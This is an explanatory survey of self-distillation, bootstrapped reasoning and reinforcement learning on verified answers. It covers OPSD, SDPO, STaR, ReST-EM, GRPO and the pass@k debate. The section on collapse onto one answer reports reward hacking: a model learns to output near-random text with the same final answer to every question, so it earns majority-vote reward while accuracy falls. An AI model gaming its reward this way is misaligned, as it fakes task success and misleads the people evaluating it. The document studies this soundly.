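Suppose the student is computing 37 × 48 and has written "37 × 50 − 37 ×". It gives the next token "3" a probability of 0.6 and the correct "2" a probability of 0.4. The teacher, whose prompt contains the worked solution, gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The log-ratio of teacher to student is −1.79 for "3" and +0.81 for "2", so the update corrects that specific token. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which raises the probability of sampled answers that a verifier accepts, would give every token in the answer the same training signal. The usual RLVR algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), uses the average reward of a group of answers as its baseline.

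**On-policy self-distillation (OPSD)**, the method of Zhao and colleagues, uses a reference solution as z. The solutions came from a stronger model, so the extra information comes from outside. Qwen3 models can answer directly or after a long stretch of "thinking", and Zhao and colleagues paired a thinking teacher with a student whose thinking was switched off. They kept the teacher at its initial weights. They also capped each possible token's contribution to the loss, because style words such as reasoning connectives otherwise dominated it.

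OPSD raised Qwen3-1.7B's average accuracy on three sets of competition mathematics problems from 37.1% to 43.4%, while GRPO reached 37.7%. It raised Qwen3-8B's from 61.8% to 64.8%, while GRPO reached 64.0%. These scores come from the best checkpoint of each run. At the fixed end point of 100 steps, the 8B model trained with OPSD scored 63.4%, slightly below GRPO's best. OPSD used much less compute, generating one answer of up to 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO generated eight of up to 16,000 each.

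*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) introduces self-distillation policy optimisation (**SDPO**), which needs no reference solutions. If another of the model's attempts at the problem has passed the tests, z contains that attempt. For a failed attempt, z can also contain the test output, such as a division-by-zero error and the line where it occurred. The model writes the solutions, but the tests determine which are correct, and the error messages provide new information from outside the model.

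On LiveCodeBench v6, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B from 27.9% to 48.8%, while GRPO reached 41.2%. Across four science subjects and a tool-use task, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%. Error messages and past solutions each helped, and using both worked best. SDPO's advantage grew with model size, and on Qwen2.5-1.5B it did worse than GRPO, presumably because a weak model uses the feedback in its prompt poorly.

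Late in training, the student was more accurate on the training problems than the teacher had been at the start, so the initial teacher's accuracy did not limit the student's. The teacher also improved, because its weights slowly followed the student's. When the teacher used the student's current weights instead, training eventually diverged.

*Self-Distillation Zero* (He, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) reduces the outside information to one bit per answer, which indicates whether the final result matches the known one. In the first phase, the model answers questions and then revises its answers, starting over if the first try was wrong and rephrasing it if it was right. The researchers keep the revisions that end in a correct result and fine-tune the model on 6,000 texts, each made up of a first answer and its revision. In the second phase, the teacher's prompt contains the student's whole answer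 and a phrase that reveals whether it was right, and the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities.

Across eight mathematics and coding benchmarks, Qwen3-4B-Instruct's score rose from 49.8% to 57.6% after the first phase and 60.3% after the second. Most of the improvement came from the filtering and fine-tuning in the first phase. The second phase roughly halved answer length, but gave only marginal gains without the first. GRPO reached 53.1% with a comparable sampling budget and a single pass through the data, though He and colleagues note that more passes might improve its result.

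With a fixed teacher, accuracy in the second phase levelled off after about 400 steps. Replacing the teacher with the improved student raised accuracy on held-out mathematics problems by at least three more points, and it was still rising when the run ended. The plateau was therefore specific to that teacher. It is unknown how many such replacements would keep helping.

### SDPO on problems it has not trained on

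SDPO's coding result does not measure performance on new problems. Hübotter and colleagues trained on all 131 LiveCodeBench problems using a random half of each problem's tests, then evaluated on the same problems with the full set of tests. The comparison with GRPO is even because GRPO had the same advantage. The comparison with Claude Sonnet 4 is not informative because that model scored its 40.5% without this training.

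In October 2026, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, repeated the experiment with the problems split into two equal halves, one for training and one for testing. They ran each method for 200 steps with four random seeds. The changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

| | GRPO, unseen problems | SDPO, unseen problems | SDPO, training problems with unseen tests |
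|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 | −2.5 | +18.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 | −0.5 | +17.2 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +2.6 | −9.9 | +16.7 |

Each half holds only about 65 problems, so one problem changes the score by 1.5 points, and the two small losses are hard to tell from no change. The large loss on Olmo, an open model from a different family, is much clearer. The gains on training problems carried over to tests the model had not seen, presumably because a program that passes half the tests is usually correct. The model trained with SDPO had learned to solve those particular problems, and its solutions to them had become less varied than those of the model trained with GRPO.

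The new experiment also reproduces SDPO's original advantage over GRPO. After 80 steps, roughly the length of the original runs, SDPO led on the training problems for all three models. But with longer training, GRPO overtook it on both Qwen models.

The science and tool-use experiments used separate training and test questions from the start, and SDPO's gains there partly held up. When Qwen3-8B was tested on the domain it had trained on, its average score across the five domains rose from 49.6% to 66.1% with SDPO and to 67.0% with GRPO. SDPO was clearly better in chemistry and GRPO in tool use.

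The two methods differed in their effect on the other domains. Training on any one science subject with SDPO lowered average accuracy on the remaining four domains by 7.1 to 16.6 points, while GRPO raised it by 0.9 to 1.6. After SDPO training on physics, tool-use accuracy fell from 57.9% to 12.5%, though results varied widely between seeds. The pattern reversed when the models were trained on tool use, with SDPO raising accuracy elsewhere by 0.9 points and GRPO lowering it by 2.1. Hübotter and colleagues had found slightly less forgetting with SDPO than with GRPO, but they trained on code and tested on general benchmarks, so how much a model forgets may depend on the training task.

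Hübotter and colleagues also applied SDPO to single hard problems at test time, where overfitting does no harm because only that problem matters. They updated the weights after each batch of failed attempts. On nine problems that Qwen3-8B almost never solved, SDPO found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of runs. The rate was 41.5% for independent sampling from the unchanged model and 35.6% for repeated prompting with the accumulated feedback. SDPO took 321 attempts to solve one problem that neither alternative solved in 2,750. Nine problems is a small sample, but the result shows how error messages can guide a search before the first success, when RLVR has no reward to learn from.

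### What the reference solution contributes

The OPSD teacher differs from the student in two ways, since it has the reference solution and it also thinks. Adhinarta and colleagues separated these by training with the correct solution, with no solution, or with the solution to a different problem in the teacher's prompt. They did this with thinking and non-thinking teachers, then tested the students in both modes. The average accuracy of Qwen3-8B on the three mathematics sets was, in percent:

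| Solution in the teacher's prompt | Thinking teacher, tested thinking | Thinking teacher, tested not thinking | Non-thinking teacher, tested thinking | Non-thinking teacher, tested not thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct one | 65.0 | 33.1 | 64.6 | 19.5 |
| None | 65.3 | 44.6 | 64.5 | 20.4 |
| From another problem | 65.1 | 33.2 | 64.9 | 19.1 |

Before training, the model scored 63.1% with thinking and 19.3% without. Showing the teacher the correct solution made no useful difference in any column. The only large effect came from the thinking teacher, which taught the student to think even with thinking switched off. The student's answers grew several times longer, and many contained an end-of-thinking marker with no start marker before it. Since the model could already think when asked, OPSD had mostly extended an existing ability to the non-thinking mode.

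On Qwen3-1.7B, including a solution in the prompt usually helped, but a solution to a different problem worked about as well as the correct one. Adhinarta and colleagues also compared the teacher's token probabilities along a sample answer with and without the reference solution, and found them very similar. This is likely because the teacher predicts each token with everything the student has written so far in its context, and that text often determines what comes next.

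They cite three other 2026 studies that also trace OPSD's gains to the transfer of thinking. In separate experiments on models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) found that OPSD improved reasoning only under narrow conditions, which depended partly on how well the teacher's and student's reasoning modes matched. Under other conditions, it made answers longer without making them better, or lowered accuracy, sometimes to the point of collapse.

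### The direction an ideal teacher would give

Matching a teacher improves the student only if the teacher's preferences track correctness. Adhinarta and colleagues make this exact for a single question. Let R(y) be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The optimal teacher is then the exponential reweighting familiar from reinforcement learning,

π*(y) = π(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. It follows that log(π(y)/π*(y)) = log Z − R(y)/β. With the teacher held fixed, the gradient of the divergence is

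∇KL(π ‖ π*) = E[(log Z − R(y)/β) · ∇ log π(y)] = −(1/β) · ∇E[R(y)]

The log Z term vanishes because the average of ∇ log π(y) over the model's own samples is zero. Reducing the divergence therefore moves the weights in exactly the direction of the policy gradient, where expected reward rises fastest. Swapping the arguments of the KL divergence changes the factor 1/β to (e^{1/β} − 1)/Z but keeps the direction the same.

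An optimal teacher changes only the balance between right and wrong answers, keeping the relative probabilities among the right answers the same. A reference solution in the prompt can also change the teacher's style, length and choice of method, and the student has to match these changes too.

Adhinarta and colleagues tested real teachers by comparing each method's first update with the GRPO gradient on held-out problems. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. On code, GRPO's own training gradient scored +0.12, +0.07 and +0.42 on Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and Olmo, while SDPO scored −0.17, +0.01 and +0.06. On mathematics, all 24 OPSD variants across four Qwen3 models scored between −0.21 and −0.07. The results on Olmo were too noisy to interpret.

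The comparison favors GRPO because the reference direction is itself a GRPO gradient, and it describes only the first small step. On Qwen3-8B, OPSD with a thinking teacher and the correct solution had a similarity of −0.16, yet it raised accuracy without thinking from 19.3% to 33.1%. Fine-tuning directly on the reference solutions had a similarity of −0.08 and raised that accuracy to 50.0%. A negative similarity is good evidence that the teacher is far from optimal, but it predicts accuracy after 200 steps poorly. Li and colleagues also found that the teacher's token-level signal did not predict how well the trained model would perform.

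## Bootstrapped reasoning

A self-distillation teacher scores every token. Bootstrapped reasoning relies on a cruder signal, which is whether a worked solution ends in the right answer.

### STaR

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, wanted to teach step-by-step reasoning without paying people to write it. They started with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, about ten examples of worked reasoning, and a large set of questions that had an answer key but no workings. Each round of the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR) goes as follows:

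1. The model reads the worked examples, then writes reasoning and an answer for every question.
2. The loop keeps the reasoning if the answer matches the key.
3. If the answer is wrong, the model tries again with the correct answer in its prompt as a hint. The loop keeps reasoning that arrives at this answer, but leaves the hint out of the training text.
4. The loop fine-tunes the original model on everything it has kept, and the fine-tuned model starts the next round.

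On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday life, GPT-J scored 36.6% with worked examples in its prompt and 60.0% after ordinary fine-tuning on the answers. When trained with STaR, it scored 68.8% without hints and 72.5% with them, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned GPT-3, a model about 30 times larger. On GSM8K, STaR reached only 10.7%, compared with 3.1% for prompting and 5.8% for ordinary fine-tuning.

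RLVR has since replaced STaR as the standard method. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) credits it with the recent reasoning gains of models such as DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3. The two methods are closely related, because STaR's filter approximates a policy-gradient update with a reward of 1 or 0 and no baseline. Wrong answers therefore have no effect on training in STaR, while RLVR usually makes them less likely. RLVR also draws new samples after every update or every few updates, while STaR does so only once per round.

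### ReST-EM

*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) applied a similar loop to Google's much larger PaLM 2 models. Its method, ReST-EM, omits the hints. It samples 32 solutions per mathematics problem (64 for code), keeps at most ten correct ones per problem so that easy problems don't dominate, and fine-tunes the original model on them.

The name refers to expectation-maximisation (EM), a general method for fitting models with a hidden quantity, which here is the solution. For any distribution q over correct solutions to a problem x,

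log P(correct | x) ≥ −KL(q ‖ p_θ(· | x))

where p_θ is the model. The E-step chooses the q that makes the right-hand side largest, which is the model's own distribution restricted to correct solutions. Sampling and filtering approximate it. The M-step holds q fixed and moves p_θ towards it, which is fine-tuning on the kept solutions. For a model that gets 37 × 48 right 30% of the time, both sides equal log 0.3 after the E-step, so an M-step that reduces the divergence must raise its accuracy on that problem.

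This guarantee covers only the training problems. Singh and colleagues found that training accuracy rose steadily with each round while test accuracy did not. On MATH, with 7,500 training problems, the largest model scored 41.0% after two rounds and 41.9% after three. A single round with three times as many samples gave 40.3%, so repeating the rounds helped a little. On a set of 2,342 introductory coding problems, the second round lowered test accuracy, probably because the model overfitted to the smaller set.

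The trained model also had a higher pass@k than the original at every k that Singh and colleagues tried. This agrees with Song and colleagues' finding that solutions stay varied when they are filtered against true answers. With one solution to each of the same 5,000 or so MATH problems, fine-tuning on the model's own solutions worked better than fine-tuning on human-written ones, perhaps because the model's solutions were closer to what it would already write.

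### Limits of the answer key

A problem the model never solves adds nothing to the training set. With 32 samples, the chance of at least one correct solution is 28% for a problem the model solves once in a hundred tries and 3% for one it solves once in a thousand. On GSM8K, STaR ended up training on only 28.7% of the questions, and hints accounted for 0.5 percentage points of that share.

A model that improves on easier problems can then learn harder ones. When Zelikman and colleagues trained GPT-J to add numbers without hints, it did poorly on numbers of each length until it had mastered the length before. With hints, it learned several lengths at once, and its accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% after a single round. But the model needs some initial ability. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, never began to improve, even on addition.

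The key also accepts lucky answers. Suppose a share s of the model's solutions are sound and reach the right answer, and the rest hit on it with probability g. The share of unsound solutions among those that pass is then

(1 − s)g / (s + (1 − s)g)

With s = 0.3, this is 2% if a guess has a one-in-a-hundred chance of being right, as it might when the answer is a number, 32% for a guess among five options, and 54% for a yes/no question. More training does not remove these solutions, because their answers always match the key. Zelikman and colleagues found that sampling at a higher temperature, which might be expected to solve more problems, produced more lucky answers and a worse model. In the addition task, the written steps eventually became meaningless.

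A hint increases g, because a model that has seen the answer can give that answer even when its reasoning is wrong. Singh and colleagues left out hints because early trials with them produced many more solutions with correct answers but incorrect reasoning.

The supply of problems with known answers is also limited. Once the model solves most of them, more rounds of training mainly teach it to repeat itself, and a new subject requires new problems and a new answer key. Singh and colleagues had to rely on problems that people had collected.

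### Tests written by a model

In programming, a suite of tests serves as the answer key, and a model can write the tests as well as the problems. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "verification ceiling" for the limit that arises when the training set can contain only solutions that pass the tests. In its experiments, a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the problems, solutions and tests used to train a 7-billion-parameter model from Cohere. This is not strictly self-improvement, but a self-training loop with model-written tests would need the same filter.

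The student's average score rose by 3 points when DeepSeek-V3 saw a candidate solution and wrote tests aimed at its weak points, compared with tests based on the problem description alone. Tests designed to distinguish between several candidate solutions added another point. With test quality unchanged, requiring solutions to pass two tests instead of one raised the score by 3 points, but requiring three or four lowered it again.

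The stricter filters had removed a disproportionate share of the hard problems, probably because model-written tests are wrong more often on hard problems. As an illustration, if 5% of tests were wrong for easy problems and 20% for hard ones, a correct solution would pass all four tests 81% of the time on an easy problem and 41% of the time on a hard one. In a separate comparison, a training set with twice as many hard problems as easy ones beat the reverse mix by 6 points, even though solutions had to pass only 60% of their tests.

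Correctness still mattered, because with the set of problems held fixed, training on solutions that passed their tests gave scores 3 points higher than training on solutions that failed. Accepting solutions that passed 70% of their tests helped when the tests were thorough and hurt when they were basic. If a filter is too strict, the harm from losing hard problems can therefore outweigh the gain in accuracy.

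### Majority votes in place of a key

Without an answer key or tests, the loop can use the model's most common answer as the label. In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) had PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, write 32 solutions to each training question. They then fine-tuned it on all the solutions that reached the most common answer. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 74.4% to 82.1%, with both scores measured by a vote over several samples. The labels were good enough because answers with more votes were more often right. Wrong answers that won usually had few solutions behind them, so they added little to the training data.

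As in sharpening, a vote over many samples picks the model's most probable answer, whether or not it is right. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.40. If the most common wrong answer has 0.30, the right one wins, and three rounds of the exponential reweighting with β = 1 raise its probability to 64%, 83% and 93%. If the wrong answer has 0.45, it wins instead, and the right answer falls to 23%, 10% and 4%. In a vote of only 32 samples, the less probable of the two answers still wins about 25% of the time in the first case and 38% in the second, so chance affects the early rounds.

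He et al. prove that if the leading answer stays the same and every update makes it more likely, its probability converges to 1. They also trained a small model on 25 MATH problems, one at a time, using a related reward for confidence. The model's greedy answer went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one, and its correctness did not change on the other 22.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) shows that wrong labels do less harm when each update mixes many problems, as in ordinary training. With 64 to 128 problems in a batch, a problem's own gradient accounted for under 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem, so wrong labels do damage mainly when many of them push in the same direction. They did not do so on five models at the start of training, where the expected update from majority votes had the same direction as the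 update from true answers, within measurement error. Flipping 20% of the true rewards at random also left the direction unchanged, but flipping the same share by a rule based on answer length reduced the cosine similarity from 1 to 0.29.

Training on other problems can even correct a wrong majority answer. Of the hard MATH problems that were not in the training batches, 66 started with a wrong majority answer. After 20 steps of training on votes, 13 of them had a right one, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce.

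Even so, vote labels could not fully replace an answer key. On 500 MATH problems, single-sample accuracy rose by 24 points with vote labels and 26 with true labels. The accuracy of a 64-sample vote rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with vote labels and to 84.5% with true labels. Training on vote labels had mostly taught the model to give in one try the answer it would have reached by voting.

### Collapse onto one answer

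Longer training can produce the kind of error that all problems share. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for each answer that matched the majority of 32. When they trained on MATH or on past AIME problems, peak accuracy on other competition problems was about twice the base model's and matched that of training with true answers. On DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, the model reached 75% of the final performance of training with true answers. Its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed.

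The reward jumped as accuracy fell because the model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. This is reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing the task. The strategy is optimal for this reward because samples that all give the same answer all agree with the majority. Training on MATH ended the same way after more than two passes through the data.

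Shafayat and colleagues found several partial remedies. True answers for 1% of the problems were enough to show when to stop training. Training on the easiest third of DAPO, measured by how strongly the votes agreed, prevented the collapse for at least three passes and roughly matched training with true answers on the full set. Taking the votes once from the base model, instead of repeatedly from the changing one, also kept training stable. This may have a drawback, since Wilson and colleagues found that such fixed labels produced much less of the true update, although they were nearly as accurate.

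In their 2026 follow-up, He and colleagues tested majority voting and four confidence-based rewards on Qwen3-1.7B. In nearly every setting, performance rose and then fell, and the most stable combination only delayed the fall to about 1,000 steps. Over 600 steps, training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. With few problems, the model soon settles on one answer to each. All its samples for a problem then earn the same reward, so the updates stop before the model learns to give the same answer to every problem.

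In one run, He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which nearly all the majority answers were wrong, and accuracy on other competition problems still improved. With so few correct labels, the gain must have another source. The model may have become more consistent on problems where its most common answer was already right, or its formatting may have improved. Wilson and colleagues note that Qwen models can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness.

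A stable run can also settle on wrong answers to the problems it trains on. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a small Qwen2.5 model trained on the AIME 2025 problems. Almost all the majority votes were wrong from the start, and agreement between the model's samples approached 100% while its accuracy fell to zero. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the share of wrong majorities rises sharply with difficulty, so votes are least reliable on the problems where the model has most to learn.

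Better voting rules can help. The two-stage vote in *Dual Consensus* (Du, Cao and colleagues, 2026) beat plain majority voting on eight benchmarks, and the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists several other refinements. But the labels still come from the model's own distribution, so agreement does not independently guarantee that they are correct.

### From short sums to long ones

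Arithmetic is the clearest case of a model improving far beyond its starting data by training on its own answers. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) summarise their result as going from 10-digit to 100-digit addition. They describe two versions of the experiment in detail, both using a transformer of only 14 million parameters trained from scratch.

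In the first version, the model read and wrote numbers with the last digit first. It started by training on 2 million correct sums of up to 16 digits. In each later round, it answered 50,000 sums that were one digit longer, then trained on those answers and all the earlier data. Nobody checked the answers, yet the model reached near-perfect accuracy on 100-digit sums. The second version used the normal digit order and started from sums of up to 10 digits. It broke down after a few rounds without a filter, but discarding unusually short answers kept it above 98% accuracy up to 70 digits.

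Addition suits the method because the same rule works for numbers of any length. When numbers are written with the last digit first, each digit of the answer depends only on two input digits and a carry. A model that has learned this rule for 16 digits needs little more to handle 17. The rule follows from the original correct examples, so the loop needs no new information about addition, only practice applying the rule to longer numbers. The researchers could also generate unlimited problems and measure their difficulty exactly, which let them increase the length in steps the model could manage.

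Each round must be nearly free of errors. Going from 16 to 100 digits one at a time takes 84 rounds. If accuracy fell by 1% of its value in each round, it would end at 43%, while a loss of 0.1% per round would leave 92%. Lee and colleagues saw errors build up this way in the runs that failed, and called it an error avalanche. When they added errors on purpose, the model tolerated them up to a threshold, which was higher after 20 rounds than after 5. It memorised many of its mistakes but treated them as exceptions. Errors that resembled its own, such as dropped digits, did more damage than random wrong answers. Wilson and colleagues similarly found that errors following a shared rule did more damage than random ones.

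The most common errors made answers too short, so a filter that compared answer lengths removed many of them. The filter doesn't check answers against correct ones, but it relies on the researchers' knowledge that longer sums have longer results.

Multiplication needed a stronger filter. Lee and colleagues trained five models from different random starting points and kept an answer only if at least four agreed. For products of a five-digit and a six-digit number, this raised the accuracy of the training data from 31% to 93.3%. Separately trained models make different mistakes, so their agreement is better evidence that an answer is correct than agreement among samples from one model. With both the vote and the length filter, the models progressed from five-digit to nine-digit factors in 31 rounds. The models had to write out the intermediate steps, because without them they did too poorly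 on slightly larger products for the loop to work.

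## Whether reinforcement learning on checked answers exceeds the base model

RLVR has produced much larger gains than STaR did. Researchers disagree about whether the trained model has gained new abilities or only needs fewer tries to find answers its base model would eventually have found.

### How GRPO turns checked answers into updates

Most of the studies in this dispute use GRPO, which handles each question as follows:

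1. The current model writes a group of G answers.
2. The verifier gives each answer a reward r of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The algorithm computes each answer's advantage, A = (r − mean) / (standard deviation), over the rewards in the group.
4. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

If m of the G answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of √((G − m)/m) and each wrong one −√(m/(G − m)). If the model answers 37 × 48 sixteen times and is right once, the advantages are +3.87 for the right answer and −0.26 for each wrong one. If it is right eight times, they are +1 and −1. GRPO therefore reinforces a right answer more strongly when right answers are rare. It also limits how far an answer's probability can move in one update, and it usually includes a penalty for drifting from a reference model.

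A group with no right answers still teaches the model nothing, because every advantage is zero. For a question that the model solves with probability 0.001, this happens in 0.999¹⁶ = 98.4% of groups. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* gives the chance that a group contains both right and wrong answers as

1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

where p is the chance of solving the question in one try. This is largest at p = 1/2, so GRPO gets the least from the questions that lie furthest beyond the model's present ability.

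### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek made the method prominent in January 2025 with R1-Zero, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company trained it from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, without the usual fine-tuning on written solutions. The reward depended only on the answer's correctness and format. DeepSeek avoided learned judges because it had seen models exploit them in large-scale training.

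Training ran for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 answers per question. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with a single try, and a majority vote reached 86.7%. Both final scores are well above the human competitors' average. The model's answers grew much longer, and it began to check its work and try alternative approaches, although DeepSeek had not trained it on examples of this. Accuracy and length both jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length after 8,200 steps, so the old limit had probably been reducing the model's accuracy.

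*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identifies a bias in GRPO that can make wrong answers progressively longer, so longer answers are not always a sign of better reasoning. The paper also proposes a correction for the bias.

The rise from 15.6% to 77.9% is in single-try accuracy, so it doesn't show how well the base model could have done with many tries. DeepSeek gives the base model much of the credit. It says that pre-training on mathematics and code lets the model generate plausible solutions, and that reinforcement learning then picks out and strengthens the good ones.

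### Base models with many tries

Three months later, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared trained models with their starting models at values of k up to 1,024. For mathematics, the researchers tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B on six benchmarks ranging from GSM8K to AIME 2024. They also tested models on programming and on mathematics problems with images.

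The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32B base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at k = 128. Base models overtook even trained models that had scored nearly 30 points higher at k = 1. In Yue and colleagues' own training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell.

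The choice of algorithm made little difference. With each of the six tested, the trained model's pass@1 stayed about 43 points below the base model's pass@256, so none came close to making the base model's occasional successes reliable. Sampling 32 answers per question during training instead of 8 helped slightly, as did raising the trained model's temperature at test time, but the base model still had the higher pass@k at large k.

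By contrast, a 7B model distilled from the solutions of a stronger teacher, DeepSeek-R1, beat its base model at every k. DeepSeek had found a similar contrast with 32B models. The distilled model scored 72.6% on AIME 2024 and the one trained by reinforcement learning scored 47.0%, according to figures quoted in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). A teacher's solutions can contain methods that the student would hardly ever try, and a verifier can't reward those methods until the student tries them.

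Yue and colleagues also argue that the base model's distribution already contains the trained model's reasoning. Their evidence is perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a model finds the tokens of a text on average:

PPL(y | x) = exp( −(1/T) · Σ_t log P(y_t | x, y_{<t}) )

On two AIME problems, the trained model's answers had about the same perplexity under the base model as the base model's own more typical answers. This is weak evidence, because perplexity averages over all tokens and may barely rise even when a few decisive ones are very unlikely. If five tokens in a 1,000-token answer have a probability of 1% instead of nearly 100%, perplexity rises by only 2.3%, but the answer becomes ten billion times less likely. A direct comparison on AIME 2024 is more convincing, since the base model also solved nearly every problem that the trained model solved.

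The claim that reinforcement learning stays within the base model can mean three things:

- The trained model produces nothing that the base model could not produce in principle.
- It produces nothing that the base model could not produce in a realistic number of tries.
- It gains no skill that carries over to new kinds of problem.

A language model gives every token some probability above zero, so in principle it could produce any text even before reinforcement learning, unless the sampling rule cuts off unlikely tokens. The same is true before distillation and every other kind of training, so this sets no useful limit. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would form a correct solution in an astronomical number of tries, and they base their argument on budgets of about 1,000 tries.

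### Lucky guesses at large k

With so many samples, some of the base model's successes may be luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program making 1,024 random guesses per problem would include the right answer on 64% of problems. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes CoT-Pass@K, where CoT stands for chain of thought, the written reasoning. This measure uses the usual pass@k formula but counts a sample as correct only if both its reasoning and its final answer are right.

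One study compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version of that model trained by reinforcement learning. It used ordinary pass@k and a stricter measure that also requires correct reasoning, which a model with 8 billion parameters judged several times for each response. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up, as Yue and colleagues had found. On the stricter measure, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The gap was clearest on the 2025 problems, which appeared after the base model's training data ended. The gap was smaller on two easier benchmarks, where the base model needed only a few tries, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

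Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection about lucky guesses and read some solutions by hand. Among the hardest GSM8K problems that the base model solved, 24 of 25 had at least one solution with sound reasoning. The same was true of five of six among the hardest AIME problems, but that sample is too small to show how common lucky guesses are. The base models also caught up on programming problems, where luck is a less likely explanation because a guess rarely passes a full set of tests. But Wen and colleagues cite another training project whose model kept its lead on programming problems at large k.

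The stricter measure also depends on the judge. Rajput and colleagues found that a fixed judge missed more errors in the work of stronger models, and the same bias could favor the trained model here. Counting reasoning as correct only when every judgement was favorable reduces this risk, and the trained model still scored well under that rule.

Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding only the answer can improve the reasoning. Let p be the share of samples with sound reasoning, and let α and β be the chances that sound and unsound reasoning lead to the right answer. In a large group, the average advantages are

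sound: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ  unsound: −p(α − β)/σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With p = 0.2, α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, these are +1.46 and −0.36, so sound reasoning becomes more common. As with STaR, however, lucky answers still earn the full reward. In their own training run, the model eventually answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial share of the reasoning was still flawed.

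Sometimes the written reasoning has little influence on the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 puzzle and mathematics tasks. They cut the reasoning short at each token and measured how much this changed the probability of the model's final answer. In 19 of the 40 tasks, the reasoning mattered less after training. Where the reasoning ended up vague and had little effect on the answer, training the model to answer directly worked about as well. The reasoning reliably became more important only in tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points.

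### Making unsolved problems solvable

The runs that Yue and colleagues examined may also have been too short or too narrow. In the 2025 ProRL project, researchers trained models for longer and reported new reasoning patterns. But as Wen and colleagues note, they also acknowledged a loss in pass@k, so longer training did not simply remove the trade-off.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, from June 2026, addresses the questions on which every answer is wrong. In each round, the researchers sample 256 answers to every training problem to find the problems at the edge of the model's ability. A stronger model writes solutions to 20 to 43 of these problems. The researchers fine-tune the model on those solutions, then run GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty.

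After three rounds, average pass@256 on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH was 9.8 points higher than for the base models. Ordinary RLVR changed it by −0.5 points. The numbers of problems that each model failed to solve in 256 tries, out of 560, were:

| | Unsolved before | Of these, solved after | Unsolved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 86 | 53 | 38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50 | 15 | 39 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71 | 29 | 44 |
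| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 170 | 90 | 101 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 161 | 39 | 128 |
| Total | 538 | 226 | 350 |

Some of the 226 newly solved problems were probably solved by luck. A problem with a success rate of 0.2% per try has a 40% chance of being solved in a fresh set of 256 tries, without any training. But chance should also turn about as many solved problems into unsolved ones, and the totals imply that only 38 changed in that direction.

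The cause of the improvement is less clear. The teacher's solutions are outside information, and the experiment has no comparison that separates their effect from the effect of reinforcement learning. The starting scores are also suspiciously low. The DeepSeek model in the table, which Wen and colleagues used as their judge of mathematical reasoning, solved only 15.2% of the MATH problems in one try. Part of the gain may come from learning to finish an answer within the length limit or to present it in the expected format.

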